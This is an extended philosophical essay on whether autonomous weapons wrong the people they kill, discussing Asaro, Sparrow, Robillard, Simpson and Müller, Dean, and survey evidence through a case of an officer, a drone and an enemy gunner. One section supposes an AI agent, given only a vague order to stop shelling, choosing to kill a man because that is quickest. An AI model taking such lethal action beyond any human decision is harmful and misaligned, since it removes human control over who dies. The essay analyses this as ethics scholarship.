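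The exception applies less readily to machines. The soldier may fire without thinking because her own life is in danger, but a sentry robot has no life to lose. If an intruder destroys it, its owners lose only a robot. If the robot guards people who would die while it waited for an operator, the case for letting it fire seems about as strong as the soldier's. That leaves a weaker rule for fast combat, under which a human must decide whenever there is time, and must answer for having put a weapon where there would be no time to decide. Asaro is willing to debate exemptions for reactive armour and anti-ballistic missile defences, but these are meant to stop projectiles, not people.

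### Does the objection stop with a moral principle?

Anderson and Waxman discuss four objections to autonomous weapons. One is that it is simply wrong to take the human moral agent out of the decision to fire. They find this objection hard to argue with because it "stops with a moral principle" that people can only accept or reject.

They add that it is unclear where the wrong would begin. In one of their examples, a small robot protects peacekeepers from snipers. At first it looks for enemy weapons and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to shoot. The next version shoots unless the soldier vetoes it. Then the enemy learns to jam the radio link, so engineers cut the link and have the robot rely on its own programming, though nobody had set out to remove the human. In a later paper, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, they predict that machines will come to take potentially lethal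 actions largely because people conclude, over decades, that machines sometimes do certain tasks better.

Asaro answers that the principle has a basis in the law of war, which was written for human agents and requires them to interpret, consider consequences and show compassion. He argues that due process and the structure of law generally also require a human legal agent, whether or not morality does. More recently, Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, relates human control over weapons to the importance of choice, to agency as a component of dignity and to the structure of the law of war.

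The answer only partly succeeds. A traffic law that requires "the driver" to stop at a red light presupposes a human driver, because no other kind existed when legislators wrote it, but it doesn't follow that the law forbids driverless cars. To show that the law of war requires human judgement rather than merely presupposing it, Asaro has to say what the judgement is for. He replies that a human life deserves consideration before anyone takes it, which is again a moral principle. Still, this explains more than a bare ban on killing by machine, and Anderson and Waxman's justification also has to end at a basic principle, for example that fewer civilian deaths are better.

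Their complaint applies better to some of Asaro's allies. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay that the group did not endorse, recalls its author's proposal to make "machines shall not decide to kill" the core of a convention, and reports that almost everyone who considered machines making that decision found the idea abhorrent.

As for the peacekeepers' robot, Asaro draws the line where a human is no longer meaningfully involved in each decision to use lethal force. He accuses his opponents of reversing the slippery slope argument by treating the final robot as acceptable because each step towards it seemed harmless. This is a little unfair, since they explicitly say that gradual development doesn't refute the objection. But he is right that we can still distinguish a robot that requests human approval before using force from one that can't, even if the boundary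 is blurred.

### Recognizing someone with dignity

Dignity has a small part in the 2012 article and a much larger one in what came after. Saxon reports a 2014 talk in which Asaro argued that letting a machine take a life demeans the value of life. He said that because death is irrevocable, those killed deserve a valid reason, and that people deserve respect before anyone deprives them of their rights. Software cannot give this respect, he said, because its calculations are "locked in" and leave no room for moral growth.

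Brand (2023), in *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war*, bases his account of Asaro's position on Asaro's 2020 chapter, *Autonomous Weapons and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Brand, Asaro and Sparrow require whoever decides to be aware of the other human's intrinsic value as well as to perform accurately, while the roboticist Ronald Arkin requires only accurate performance. A program could correctly label the gunner "human, combatant, still fighting" every time without grasping that his death would be a loss. Recognizing his dignity means understanding that the label refers to a man whose life has value in itself. The corporal who picked him from the top of the list had the capacity to understand this but didn't use it.

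The new condition may also weaken the old conclusion. On Asaro's 2012 argument, no level of performance could ever qualify a machine. In a footnote, Brand describes Asaro, Sparrow and Arkin as all open to the possibility that machines might one day meet the necessary moral standards, though this may not represent the chapter fairly. But if machines are disqualified because they lack awareness of human worth, there seems to be no reason to disqualify one that had it.

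Saxon rejects the whole approach, holding that dignity depends on how we are treated and why, "not who or what is treating us". One piece of support is a ruling by the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal that murder is not in itself an outrage upon personal dignity. This seems weak evidence, because the tribunal was separating two offences and did not need to decide whether murder is disrespectful. Saxon thinks autonomous weapons violate the dignity of the living, by taking away their responsibility to think about such decisions. That would be a reason to keep the officer at her console, but it would not give the gunner a complaint of his own.

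### Rights instead of hostility

Asaro's appeal to awareness of the victim's worth brings him closer to Nagel, who wanted hostile acts to be aimed at their victim as a subject. But Nagel starts with a fight between people and asks whether the attack suits its target, while Asaro starts with a right that everybody has and asks who may override it, and after what kind of thought. He suggests that similar arguments might apply to automated arrest, deportation, eviction and refusal of healthcare, none of which requires anyone to be hostile.

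Nagel's and Asaro's accounts also differ on particular cases. Nagel says that a soldier who instantly machine-guns a man throwing grenades at him treats the man as a human being, although the soldier has no time for a considered decision. An officer might carefully study the gunner's file, confirm that he is a lawful target, and have him killed because she despises his religion. She would meet most of Asaro's 2012 conditions, but Nagel would condemn her. Nagel feared killing that had become a bureaucratic operation, whereas Asaro's model for legitimate killing is something like a well-run public office, where trained and accountable officials study each case before they decide.

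## Does an autonomous weapon break the relation between killer and killed?

Under Asaro's model, there is at least an official to question after a killing. Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that autonomous weapons might leave nobody to question. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misread its orders. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that bombing them would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should try instead. He argues roughly as follows.

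1. People can fight a war justly only if they can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths of the enemies they kill.
2. They cannot hold the programmers responsible, because the programmers could neither predict nor control what an autonomous system would choose.
3. They cannot hold the commanding officer responsible, because her orders influenced the choice without determining it.
4. They cannot hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.
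5. So it is wrong to use such a weapon in war.

Sparrow supports the opening premise by appealing to respect. "The least we owe our enemies", he writes, is to allow that their lives are worth enough for someone to accept responsibility for their deaths. An army that won't do this treats them like vermin. The relatives of the dead are also entitled to learn who was responsible and what the reasons were. He accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody can justly take the blame for a death, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

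The premise about the programmers is plausible if they warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong people. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home. The premise about the officer is harder to defend. Armies already hold an officer responsible when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place, because she accepted that risk when she gave the order to fire. Sparrow replies that this treats a "smart" weapon as merely an inaccurate one. He thinks that if the weapon really chooses its own targets, it is unfair to blame the officer for choices she did not control.

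Sparrow thinks a machine would have to be able to suffer before anyone could punish it. We could dock its wages or destroy it, but this would not be punishment unless its suffering mattered to us as human suffering does. If it later turned out to be innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare soldiers' lives, because it would be a soldier too. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley argues that a useful military robot would need to respond properly to blame, since it would certainly make mistakes. But a robot could correct its behaviour after a reprimand without suffering, so it might meet Cogley's requirement and still fail Sparrow's.

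### Who answers for the gunner?

The surrendering column suits Sparrow's argument well, since the officer presumably wanted none of those deaths. But in the gunner's case, the officer who launched the drone at dawn wanted to kill the people shelling her army, and the drone killed one of them. She can't plead that it did something she never intended. To show that she isn't responsible, Sparrow needs the more general claim he makes early in the article, that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does.

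This isn't true of human agents. A woman who pays a killer to murder her husband is responsible for the murder, even though the killer is also responsible and chose to take the job, the day and the weapon. According to *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, an article from the technology-ethics institute IEET, the law has long dealt with people who direct the wrongdoing of others and has several doctrines for it. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) objects that the argument for a gap assumes commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. He thinks superiors can be responsible because they are in command. That seems right about the officer, who controlled whether the drone would attack anyone in those twenty square kilometres, though not whom.

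So somebody can answer for the gunner's death. But answering for a death doesn't amount to recognizing the victim, as the sleeping colonel shows.

### Nobody decides

By 2016 Sparrow had moved from blame to the relation between killer and killed. He takes from Nagel the requirement that a killer have an interpersonal relationship with the victim. When an autonomous weapon launches an attack, he writes, this relationship is missing, and "in some fundamental sense there is no one who decides" whether the target should live or die. This argument applies to the gunner as well as the surrendering soldiers, because it doesn't depend on anything having gone wrong.

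Sparrow raises a difficulty for himself. Saying that nobody decided means discounting the officer's decision to launch, and the obvious reason to discount it is that the robot did the killing. But only agents can kill in this sense. When a person murders someone with a hammer, the hammer isn't the murderer. If the weapon is the killer, it must be some kind of agent, which Sparrow finds problematic unless engineers build machines that really are moral agents.

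Such machines would not make the argument work either. As Skerker and colleagues allow, a full moral agent could do the acknowledging itself, so there would still be a relation between killer and killed, though one party to it would be artificial. The strong argument therefore requires a machine with enough agency to replace the officer as the killer, but not enough to take her part in the relation.

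If the weapon is instead a tool, the officer kills the gunner with it, and the relation is between her and whoever it hits. She doesn't know who that will be, and it may not yet be determined when she launches the drone. Sparrow grants that neither point rules out respect, since people who use cruise missiles and mines are in much the same position. So the strong argument fails if the weapon is a tool, and he relies instead on the claim that people widely regard killing by robot as disrespectful.

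Writers on the subject often use both descriptions at once. *Warfare* (2026), an introductory survey, defines these weapons as ones that may "act independently when making kill–no–kill decisions". The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* sets out an argument that if it is wrong to treat persons as mere means, it also seems wrong to have a mere means decide how to treat them. But a mere means doesn't decide anything. If the weapon is only the officer's means, she decides how to treat the gunner. Sparrow complains that advocates of these weapons praise their capacity for complex decisions and then insist that the weapons are only tools.

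### The case for calling it a tool

Anyone who takes the tool view has to explain how the officer can stand in a relation to a man she has never heard of. In a comparable case, an old man's will leaves money to "whoever is nursing me when I die", and the nurse turns out to be someone who started work after he had lost consciousness. She can still be grateful to him, because the gift is from him. His executor may have to use some judgement if two people shared the nursing, but the gift still comes from the old man. Apparently an intention can reach a person whom nobody had in mind, even with another agent's judgement in between.

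The officer's intention could apply to the gunner in the same way, through the target description. She meant someone in his position to be killed, and it would be evasive of her to say that the software killed him.

Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, goes further and denies that anything could lie between a tool and a responsible killer. He argues that an autonomous weapon is either a genuine agent or a social institution in physical form. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, argues that if the weapon really makes decisions, it is responsible for them and has rights or interests that we must take into account. If it doesn't, the people who designed, deployed and used it are responsible, as with any other harm that many people cause together. He concludes that there is no gap in responsibility, because these are the only two possibilities. He also believes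 that no program will ever be conscious, but the argument doesn't depend on this.

Robillard uses "institution" to mean something like a set of procedures for making decisions. In his blog post *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), he says it is morally unimportant whether such procedures run as software or in an office building full of workers. He worries that talk of gaps gives designers and commanders an excuse not to examine their own conduct after something goes wrong. This is a good reason not to excuse the officer.

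However, comparing the drone to an office building should worry anyone who hopes to satisfy Nagel, who feared that hostile treatment could turn into a bureaucratic operation. If the drone works like a small office, the officer who sent it has subjected the gunner to that kind of operation. The drone also lacks the people in a real office, one of whom might object. Robillard shows who should answer for the gunner's death, but not that anyone recognized the gunner.

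### Between a tool and a person

In 2016, Sparrow doesn't entirely give up the strong argument. He says that even if the machine is not a full moral agent, it is tempting to regard it as an "artificial agent" with enough agency, or something close enough to it, to disrupt the "transmission" of the officer's intention. Nobody would then be responsible for the deaths, and he thinks it would be implausible to say the officer was acknowledging the humanity of the people the machine killed.

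Robillard calls this kind of position incoherent, but his argument doesn't show that it is. He uses "agent" for something that can guide itself by moral and other reasons, bear responsibility, and have rights or interests. Everything either has all of these features or lacks at least one. A young child can't yet bear responsibility, but that doesn't make her an instrument of her parents.

Sparrow relied on this point in 2007, when he compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children can make and carry out many decisions without understanding the full moral significance of what they do. He argued that the adults who send them into battle don't control them, and that the children can't answer for themselves. The problem remains even when a child is reliable. A child assassin might be more likely to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the child could still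 do something else.

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, agree that some killings fall into this space but deny that killings by robots could. Their example of one that might is the killing of James Bulger, a British toddler whom two ten-year-old boys abducted in 1993. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible. But nobody had armed those boys and sent them out to kill, whereas the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group, abducted children in and around northern Uganda and made them fight. Simpson and Müller think the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are obviously responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give someone a task that needs moral competence when you know he lacks it, just as it is negligent to hand a learner the car keys and let her drive off alone. On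 this argument, a weapon's partial autonomy does not excuse the people who deploy it.

The argument works against anyone who was wrong to send the child or the weapon. But suppose regulators have tested the drone thoroughly, the officer uses it exactly as they recommend, and it kills a shepherd. The officer hasn't been negligent. Simpson and Müller handle such cases with an idea from engineering, the tolerance level, which is the degree of reliability that a system must achieve. If a bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, or because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it when the limit was five, that person is responsible. If the builder did everything properly and the bridge falls in the kind of flood that comes once in 300 years, nobody is at fault. Similarly, they think an army might permissibly use a weapon that attacked, say, one non-combatant for every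 hundred combatants, provided that civilians faced less risk than they would from an all-human army and the risk was as low as the technology allowed. Nobody would then be to blame for the remaining deaths.

Simpson and Müller close Sparrow's gap in responsibility but accept a gap in blame. They point out that we already live with similar gaps. For example, a drug company may owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates after taking its malaria tablets, even though it did nothing wrong by selling them. Since Sparrow also tolerates accidents, the remaining disagreement is fairly narrow and concerns deaths that an army could predict as a statistic and accepted in advance. If named officials tested the weapon, published its error rate and approved it, the shepherd's family would have someone to question and some reasons to hear, which is most of what Sparrow said relatives were entitled to.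 In practice, the family might not get that far. A reader commenting on Robillard's post points out that even if someone is always responsible in principle, the line of people behind a weapon may be too long for anyone to work out who.

None of this helps much with the gunner's case, because Simpson and Müller assume that combatants have no complaint about being killed. In his case, it matters whether something with a little agency can interrupt an intention that it successfully carries out. Suppose a handler releases a dog trained to attack men in a certain uniform, and it finds one and kills him. The dog has desires, picks out its victim and can't be held responsible for anything. Even so, most people would say that the handler killed the man. If a dog's agency doesn't interrupt the handler's intention, it is hard to see why a drone's agency, which is presumably less than a dog's, should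 interrupt the officer's.

Sparrow could reply that setting a dog on a man shows contempt for him. That is plausible, but it is a complaint about the handler's attitude to the man, so it assumes a relation between them and belongs to the fallback argument.

Sparrow himself puts only limited weight on artificial agents. He writes in 2016 that the argument about responsibility probably depends on a richer notion of autonomy than the one he has assumed, and that some of the weapons then being planned seemed likely to have no agency at all. In Ethics & International Affairs' *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), he explains that his earlier work was about machine agency that interrupts responsibility, while the new article is about a commander who kills people with a weapon. At one extreme there may be no relationship between the commander and the people killed,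 but with weapons closer to real ones he thinks there is a relationship of disrespect.

### Does it matter that people treat weapons as agents?

Perhaps a weapon counts as an agent because people can't make sense of its behaviour without treating it as one. Sparrow's definition of an autonomous weapon is meant to pick out systems whose behaviour we would struggle to explain without attributing beliefs, desires and reasons to them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls explaining and predicting behaviour in this way the intentional stance. A soldier hiding from a drone will do this naturally. He thinks that it has lost him or is waiting for him to move, and thinking this way may help him survive. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats an AI's autonomy as something that people collectively attribute to it, whatever its inner state.

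But the soldier only needs to predict what the drone will do. Chess players say that a program wants their queen without concluding that it has taken over its programmers' responsibilities. If agency does depend on what people collectively attribute, official practice currently favours the tool view. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) repeats the familiar position that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. It would also be strange if the officer could reduce her part in a killing by getting everyone in her unit to call the drone "he".

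### Do more capable AI agents change the answer?

In 2007 Sparrow reported predictions of machines that would act on their own reasons, revise their beliefs and learn from experience. These predictions fit the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 much better than they fitted any weapon of the time. Such an agent can break a broad instruction into steps, try something else when a step fails and give an explanation when asked. Related systems are already used in work close to targeting. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites news reports that the American military used Claude, Anthropic's model, for intelligence assessments and for planning strikes. Anthropic refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons, at least until it could ensure that they wouldn't misfire on civilians or friendly soldiers. That condition concerns mistakes, so it would not protect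 the gunner.

Making a weapon more capable does little to make it answerable for killing. Sparrow holds that a machine can be punished only if it can suffer, and a system might plan an entire campaign without being able to suffer. Simpson and Müller conjecture that engineers and operators lose responsibility only when a system can decide on its own ends, rather than pursue ends that programmers have fixed. Current agents set many of their own intermediate goals, but a person normally gives them the task. Sparrow expected that machines would easily become more than tools but would have great difficulty becoming persons, and so far this looks right.

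Greater capability supports the tool view in one respect. A better drone might act on what the officer meant instead of exactly what she specified. For example, it might spare a gunner who has abandoned his gun and is walking home, a case she overlooked in her target description. The people it killed would then more closely match those she intended to kill.

However, capable agents also allow officers to give much vaguer orders. Suppose the officer tells an agent to stop the shelling by nightfall, and gives it control of some armed drones and a radio jammer. It could jam the radio that tells the gunner where to aim, blow up his ammunition or kill him, and it kills him because that is quickest. In the original software case, the officer had decided that people of a certain description should die, but here she has decided only that the shelling should stop. She knew that someone might be killed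 and could have forbidden it, so she must answer for his death. But neither she nor any other human decided that he, or anyone else, should die. If she had given the same order to her staff, one of them would have had to make that choice.

*Robots and Respect Revisited* extends Sparrow's subject from autonomous weapons to autonomous military operations, and this agent is running a small operation. Sparrow's earlier claim that nobody decides fits this case better than it fits the drone launched at dawn. The claim also no longer requires the machine to be a killer, or an agent in any morally interesting sense, because it rests on how little the officer decided.

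This creates a problem for the relational view as well. Nagel's requirement applies to what people do to one another intentionally. If the gunner's death is only a foreseen result of the officer's order, the requirement may not apply to it, and the vaguer the officer's order was, the less she would owe him. Defenders of the view can hardly accept that, so they would have to add that an officer may not let a machine determine whether anyone is to be killed.

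## Can shared attitudes make killing by machine disrespectful?

In his fallback argument, Sparrow treats the drone as a means by which the officer who launched it at dawn kills the gunner. He locates the wrong in expressive disrespect, which depends on what an act conveys about a person's worth, regardless of the harm it does. The gunner doesn't have to feel insulted, or even know what killed him, for the killing to be disrespectful.

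### Corpses and vermin

A soldier who cuts the ears off a dead enemy causes him no suffering, yet most people think this is a war crime. Sparrow thinks this is because mutilation expresses a profound disrespect for the dead man and his humanity. Societies differ over what counts as mutilation. Some burn their dead, which others would consider an outrage. But Sparrow thinks the duty to treat even an enemy's corpse with respect is more fundamental than these customs and much less open to revision.

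Sparrow sees the same two layers in how armies treat living enemies. Armies owe them respect whatever the local customs are, but shared understandings partly determine what counts as respectful. He believes most people already feel strongly that sending a robot to kill a person expresses disrespect for the value of their life. If he is right, the officer disrespects the gunner by launching the drone.

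Sparrow doesn't have to show that the officer feels contempt. The officer might protest that she was just busy with something else and meant no insult, whereas the soldier with the knife presumably wants to degrade his victim. But suppose an army tips the enemy dead into a rubbish dump because the dump is close and the men are tired. Most people would still say that the army treated the dead like rubbish, even though nobody intended any contempt.

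A more serious difficulty is that the convention about corpses is a practice, which soldiers learn, mostly follow and expect the enemy to follow too. Sparrow can appeal only to people's opinion of autonomous weapons, which few of them had encountered when he wrote. A family that cremates its grandmother doesn't insult her just because most people in their town dislike cremation.

Sparrow also says that killing people by robot treats them like vermin. The comparison has some force whatever the public thinks, because the officer wrote a target description and turned to other work, much as people set a rat trap and go to bed without considering any particular rat. But her description picks out men who are firing on her army, whereas people trap rats for being rats.

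If the killing is disrespectful because it resembles trapping, it would be just as disrespectful in a society where nobody minded. The argument would then be the familiar claim that somebody has to consider the gunner in particular, and it would no longer depend on convention.

Sparrow has a fair answer to those who think the matter is settled because a Hellfire missile kills in the same way whoever fires it. If the drone is the officer's means of killing, then her weapon is the drone. She launched a machine that would look for someone to fire a missile at, rather than launching a missile at the gunner herself. This argument leaves room for disrespect but doesn't establish that there is any.

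### A treaty against something evil in itself

A means of war is evil in itself if using it is wrong whatever the target or result. Sparrow concludes that a treaty should put autonomous weapons in this class. Critics of a ban say it is too early to judge the weapons because nobody has seen how they perform. Sparrow replies that this objection has little force against a ban that concerns the weapons' use rather than their effects.

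He admits it is odd to put something in this category by treaty, since people are supposed to be able to recognize its members without help from the law. But he points out that many people once accepted some weapons that now belong to it, and that opinion changed only after a period of moral argument. If the campaign against autonomous weapons succeeds, he says, we will think the campaigners recognized truths that existed before the ban.

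In a footnote, Sparrow considers what happens if the treaty fails. The public might get used to the weapons, as it did to artillery and submarines, and then his argument "will eventually lapse". This is hard to reconcile with the claim about existing truths, because a truth that existed before the treaty should still hold if the treaty fails. Sparrow could say that the lasting truth is the duty to respect one's enemies, and that convention determines only what violates that duty. But then the weapons are evil only given present attitudes, which is a weaker claim than "in themselves" suggests.

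Sparrow concedes that his case is "(much) weaker" than critics of the weapons might prefer, though he thinks it strong enough to support a treaty. He may be right about the treaty. Shooting at someone who waves a white flag is treacherous because armies have agreed that the flag means surrender. States could similarly agree that sending machines to choose human targets is beneath them, and the agreement would help to create the convention that Sparrow needs. But it wouldn't show that the officer wrongs the gunner before such an agreement exists.

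Autonomous weapons also look out of place beside napalm and poison, which Nagel condemned for their cruelty. In *Robots as “Evil Means”?*, a reply to his critics Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, Sparrow (2016) argues that cruelty can't define the category of weapons that are evil in themselves, because weapons that everyone accepts also cause terrible suffering. He also denies that weapons belong in the category because they can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, since an army can lay mines in a marked and fenced field. And if these weapons were wrong only because they breached distinction and proportionality, the separate category would be redundant.

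The point about suffering is not conclusive. Perhaps, as Nagel thought, the forbidden weapons differ from others because they do more to a man than is needed to stop him, and an autonomous weapon need not do that.

### How much does a convention weigh?

Purves and Jenkins accept that public aversion to a technology counts against adopting it, but they don't want public opinion to decide the matter, since much of what sways it has nothing to do with what is right. In 2022 the philosopher Richard Dean looked for a position between theirs and Sparrow's. He granted, for the sake of argument, that revulsion at these weapons is widespread, and asked how strong a reason that is not to use them.

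Dean imagines a country that asks its enemy to send only soldiers of northern European descent, because it thinks only people of its own race are worthy opponents. The enemy can ignore this request. But suppose another country asks its enemy not to use ammunition containing copper, because it believes copper contaminates the soul. If copper-free ammunition works just as well, Dean thinks the enemy has some moral reason to use it, even though the belief looks like superstition. So a convention can deserve respect without having a sound moral basis.

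Dean thinks symbolic respect, which people show by following conventions, usually deserves only a little weight. He argues that it often gives way to other duties, such as preventing deaths. Where custom forbids touching strangers with the left hand, it is disrespectful to do so on purpose, but nobody should hesitate to use both hands to drag a stranger out of a burning car. Dean distinguishes symbolic respect from respect for persons, which many moral philosophers take to be the basis of most or all duties. Symbolic respect can seem just as inviolable because the same word is used for both.

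Dean's examples make this too easy to accept. A convention can settle what an act means without making the act trivial. "Vermin" is an insult only by convention, but calling a man vermin to his face may be a serious wrong. Dean also says that anyone who flouts a convention signals to the people who hold it that their feelings don't matter. But for Sparrow the main victim is the gunner, just as the victim of an insult is the person insulted and not everyone who understands the language.

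Even so, other moral considerations may outweigh a serious symbolic wrong. If a dead soldier had swallowed the key to a room where people were suffocating, his enemies could justifiably cut him open to get it.

A note in Sparrow's rejoinder bears on Dean's criticism, though the rejoinder is six years older. He writes that only the most hard-line moralists think some things are forbidden however many lives are at stake. He suggests that it is better to define a weapon as evil in itself if using it "will be a moral tragedy even if it saves lives". Touching a stranger with the wrong hand while saving him is no tragedy, but cutting open the soldier is closer to one, and this seems to be because of what we owe the dead, however our customs express it. So if killing by machine is a tragedy even when it saves lives, the public's dislike of it can't fully explain why.

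In the gunner's case, the officer has little reason not to choose him as a target herself. The field is empty, and she could have done so from her console if she had set aside the time. Even a weak reason in favor might then be enough to show that she should have.

### What do people object to?

Sparrow's evidence for a shared attitude is a 2013 poll of Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter. In it, 39% strongly opposed and 16% somewhat opposed robotic weapons that choose targets and fire without a human in the loop. Opposition is higher among members of the American military and veterans than among civilians, according to Good Authority, a political science site. That matters if the relevant understandings are the ones soldiers share about how to treat an enemy, though some soldiers may object simply because they don't want machines to replace them.

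The polling company Ipsos later ran several multi-country surveys for Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban. In the one published in 2021, about 61% of respondents opposed the weapons. Of them, 66% agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% worried about malfunctions. So about 40% of all respondents endorsed the moral objection. This is probably the best polling evidence for Sparrow's premise, but someone can think that killing by machine crosses a moral line without thinking that it insults the person killed.

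Pollsters disagree about how to ask people about autonomous weapons. In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that opposition weakened when he told people the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), Carpenter criticized his use of such scenarios. Horowitz answered in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that a question without a scenario mixes opinions about autonomy with opinions about weapons in general, since someone who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too.

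Fiction may also influence the answers, since someone who pictures a film robot running amok is not thinking about what the officer owes the gunner. *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous* (2015) warns of two sources of bias in surveys about robots: questions that arouse moral emotions and descriptions that make the machines seem human.

Experiments can better separate the moral objection from doubts about accuracy. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, gave 999 American adults a story about a UN-backed force fighting Boko Haram in Nigeria. The commander could attack a suspected training camp with either a drone whose remote pilot picks the target or an autonomous drone whose program picks it. When the story gave no error rates, only 7% of participants preferred the autonomous drone.

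Other participants read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. This doubled the odds that they would choose the autonomous drone, so some of the aversion apparently came from assuming that it would make more mistakes. In a separate survey, 300 people estimated the autonomous drone's risk of misidentifying targets at about 55%, against 37% for the piloted one. When participants read that the piloted drone was modestly less accurate, the odds rose another tenfold, which works out at very roughly six people in ten choosing the autonomous drone. A larger difference in accuracy had no significant further effect. Telling people that officers would have to answer for any unlawful killing of civilians didn't make them more willing to choose the autonomous drone either.

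The participants who were told the risks were equal matter most for Sparrow's argument. Judging by the odds, well over four-fifths of them still chose the human pilot, though he was no more accurate. Something other than the stated error rate moved them, and comments from a few people in the group given no error rates suggest what it was. One such comment was that killing should be done "by human hands". However, participants had to pick one of the two drones, so a faint preference counted as much as horror, and some may not have believed the figures.

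Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka also asked 1,037 other Americans to compare the two drones directly. Of these, 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a remote pilot to do it, but 71% saw no difference with regard to human dignity. Asaro could dismiss this result, because on his view the public can be wrong about what dignity requires. Sparrow's fallback is more vulnerable to it. If shared understandings are what make an act disrespectful, it matters a great deal that most of these people didn't see the act that way. He could say that "human dignity" is too abstract a phrase to capture what bothers them, and the 41% suggest that something does, though they are still a minority.

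A month later, the same team asked 836 of the original participants, among other things, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans. Those who showed more concern about dignity were more likely to prefer the piloted drone. Many of them were still willing to set that concern aside if the autonomous drone was even modestly more accurate.

This pattern also appears outside the United States. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues' *Mind over Metal* reports an experiment conducted in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

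Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The least popular use in every country was a defence system that automatically detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom (3.89). Objecting on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions predicted lower ratings for the system, but believing that AI benefits society predicted ratings about four times as strongly. These results show little sign of widespread revulsion, though respondents would probably have rated a drone that searches for people lower than a defensive system.

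Some people's objections seem firm. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, found that moral conviction about autonomous weapons was common in two American surveys, although opponents had different reasons and some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. Herzog (2026), in *Too Brutal for War*, reports an American experiment that varied the type of weapon, its effectiveness and the expected civilian deaths. Expected civilian deaths mattered most, but people also judged weapons by category, even when other features of the strike changed. A public that judges weapons this way could come to regard one as evil in itself.

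In May, Chan and Kurtis (2026, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*) registered a trial to measure how much weight people give to an objection. It would ask participants for the smallest improvement that would make them support autonomous weapons or AI judges. If many demanded a very large improvement, that would count against Dean's view that the public's attitude is easily outweighed, at least as a description of how people themselves weigh it.

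### Whose understanding counts?

Attitudes also differ between countries. In the four-country experiment, Chinese respondents supported autonomous weapons more than the others, and Jungherr and colleagues found higher support in China and Taiwan for military AI in general. So most people in the officer's country may find the drone repugnant while hardly anyone in the gunner's country does.

With corpses, the dead man's own customs seem to matter most. An army that wants to show respect will try to find out how his people bury their dead. Dean's example of copper also concerns the wishes of the people on the receiving end. By that standard, a gunner whose own army launches similar drones every morning would find it harder to complain that a drone attack shows contempt for him, though armies sometimes use weapons they find vile because the enemy has them.

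Sparrow suspects that outrage at killing by robot will grow as people try to preserve the distinction between themselves and machines. The surveys can't yet show whether he is right, because Carpenter in 2013 and Jungherr and colleagues in 2026 asked different questions. The surveys and experiments also reveal little about the customs of the people targeted. In the experiments, researchers mostly asked people at home about strikes on somebody else, and the nine-country survey left out places with active fighting, including Ukraine.

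## Must the one who kills be able to owe the victim something?

The gunner may care more about the terms on which soldiers fight one another than about how people at home feel about killing by machine, which is what surveys record. If he volunteered, he accepted that enemy soldiers would try to kill him. Skerker and colleagues argue that he accepted this only from enemies who can owe him something in return, and that a machine can't. If they are right, the officer who launched the drone at dawn broke an agreement with him, regardless of what people think of drones.

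### What soldiers give up

A claim-right is a right that other people act, or refrain from acting, in a certain way. The gunner's right not to be shot is a claim-right, so everyone else has a duty not to shoot him. If he cedes the right to certain people, he releases them from that duty. They then have a liberty-right to shoot at him, meaning they can do so without wronging him, while everyone else still has the duty.

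Skerker and colleagues illustrate this with the police. People have a duty to support just institutions, because those institutions protect everybody's rights. The police could protect nobody if every suspect could insist on his right not to be arrested, so residents cede that right to officers who do their job competently and follow due process, but not to brutal or corrupt ones. The duty also extends across borders, so a police officer doesn't wrong a foreign tourist by making her obey a lawful command.

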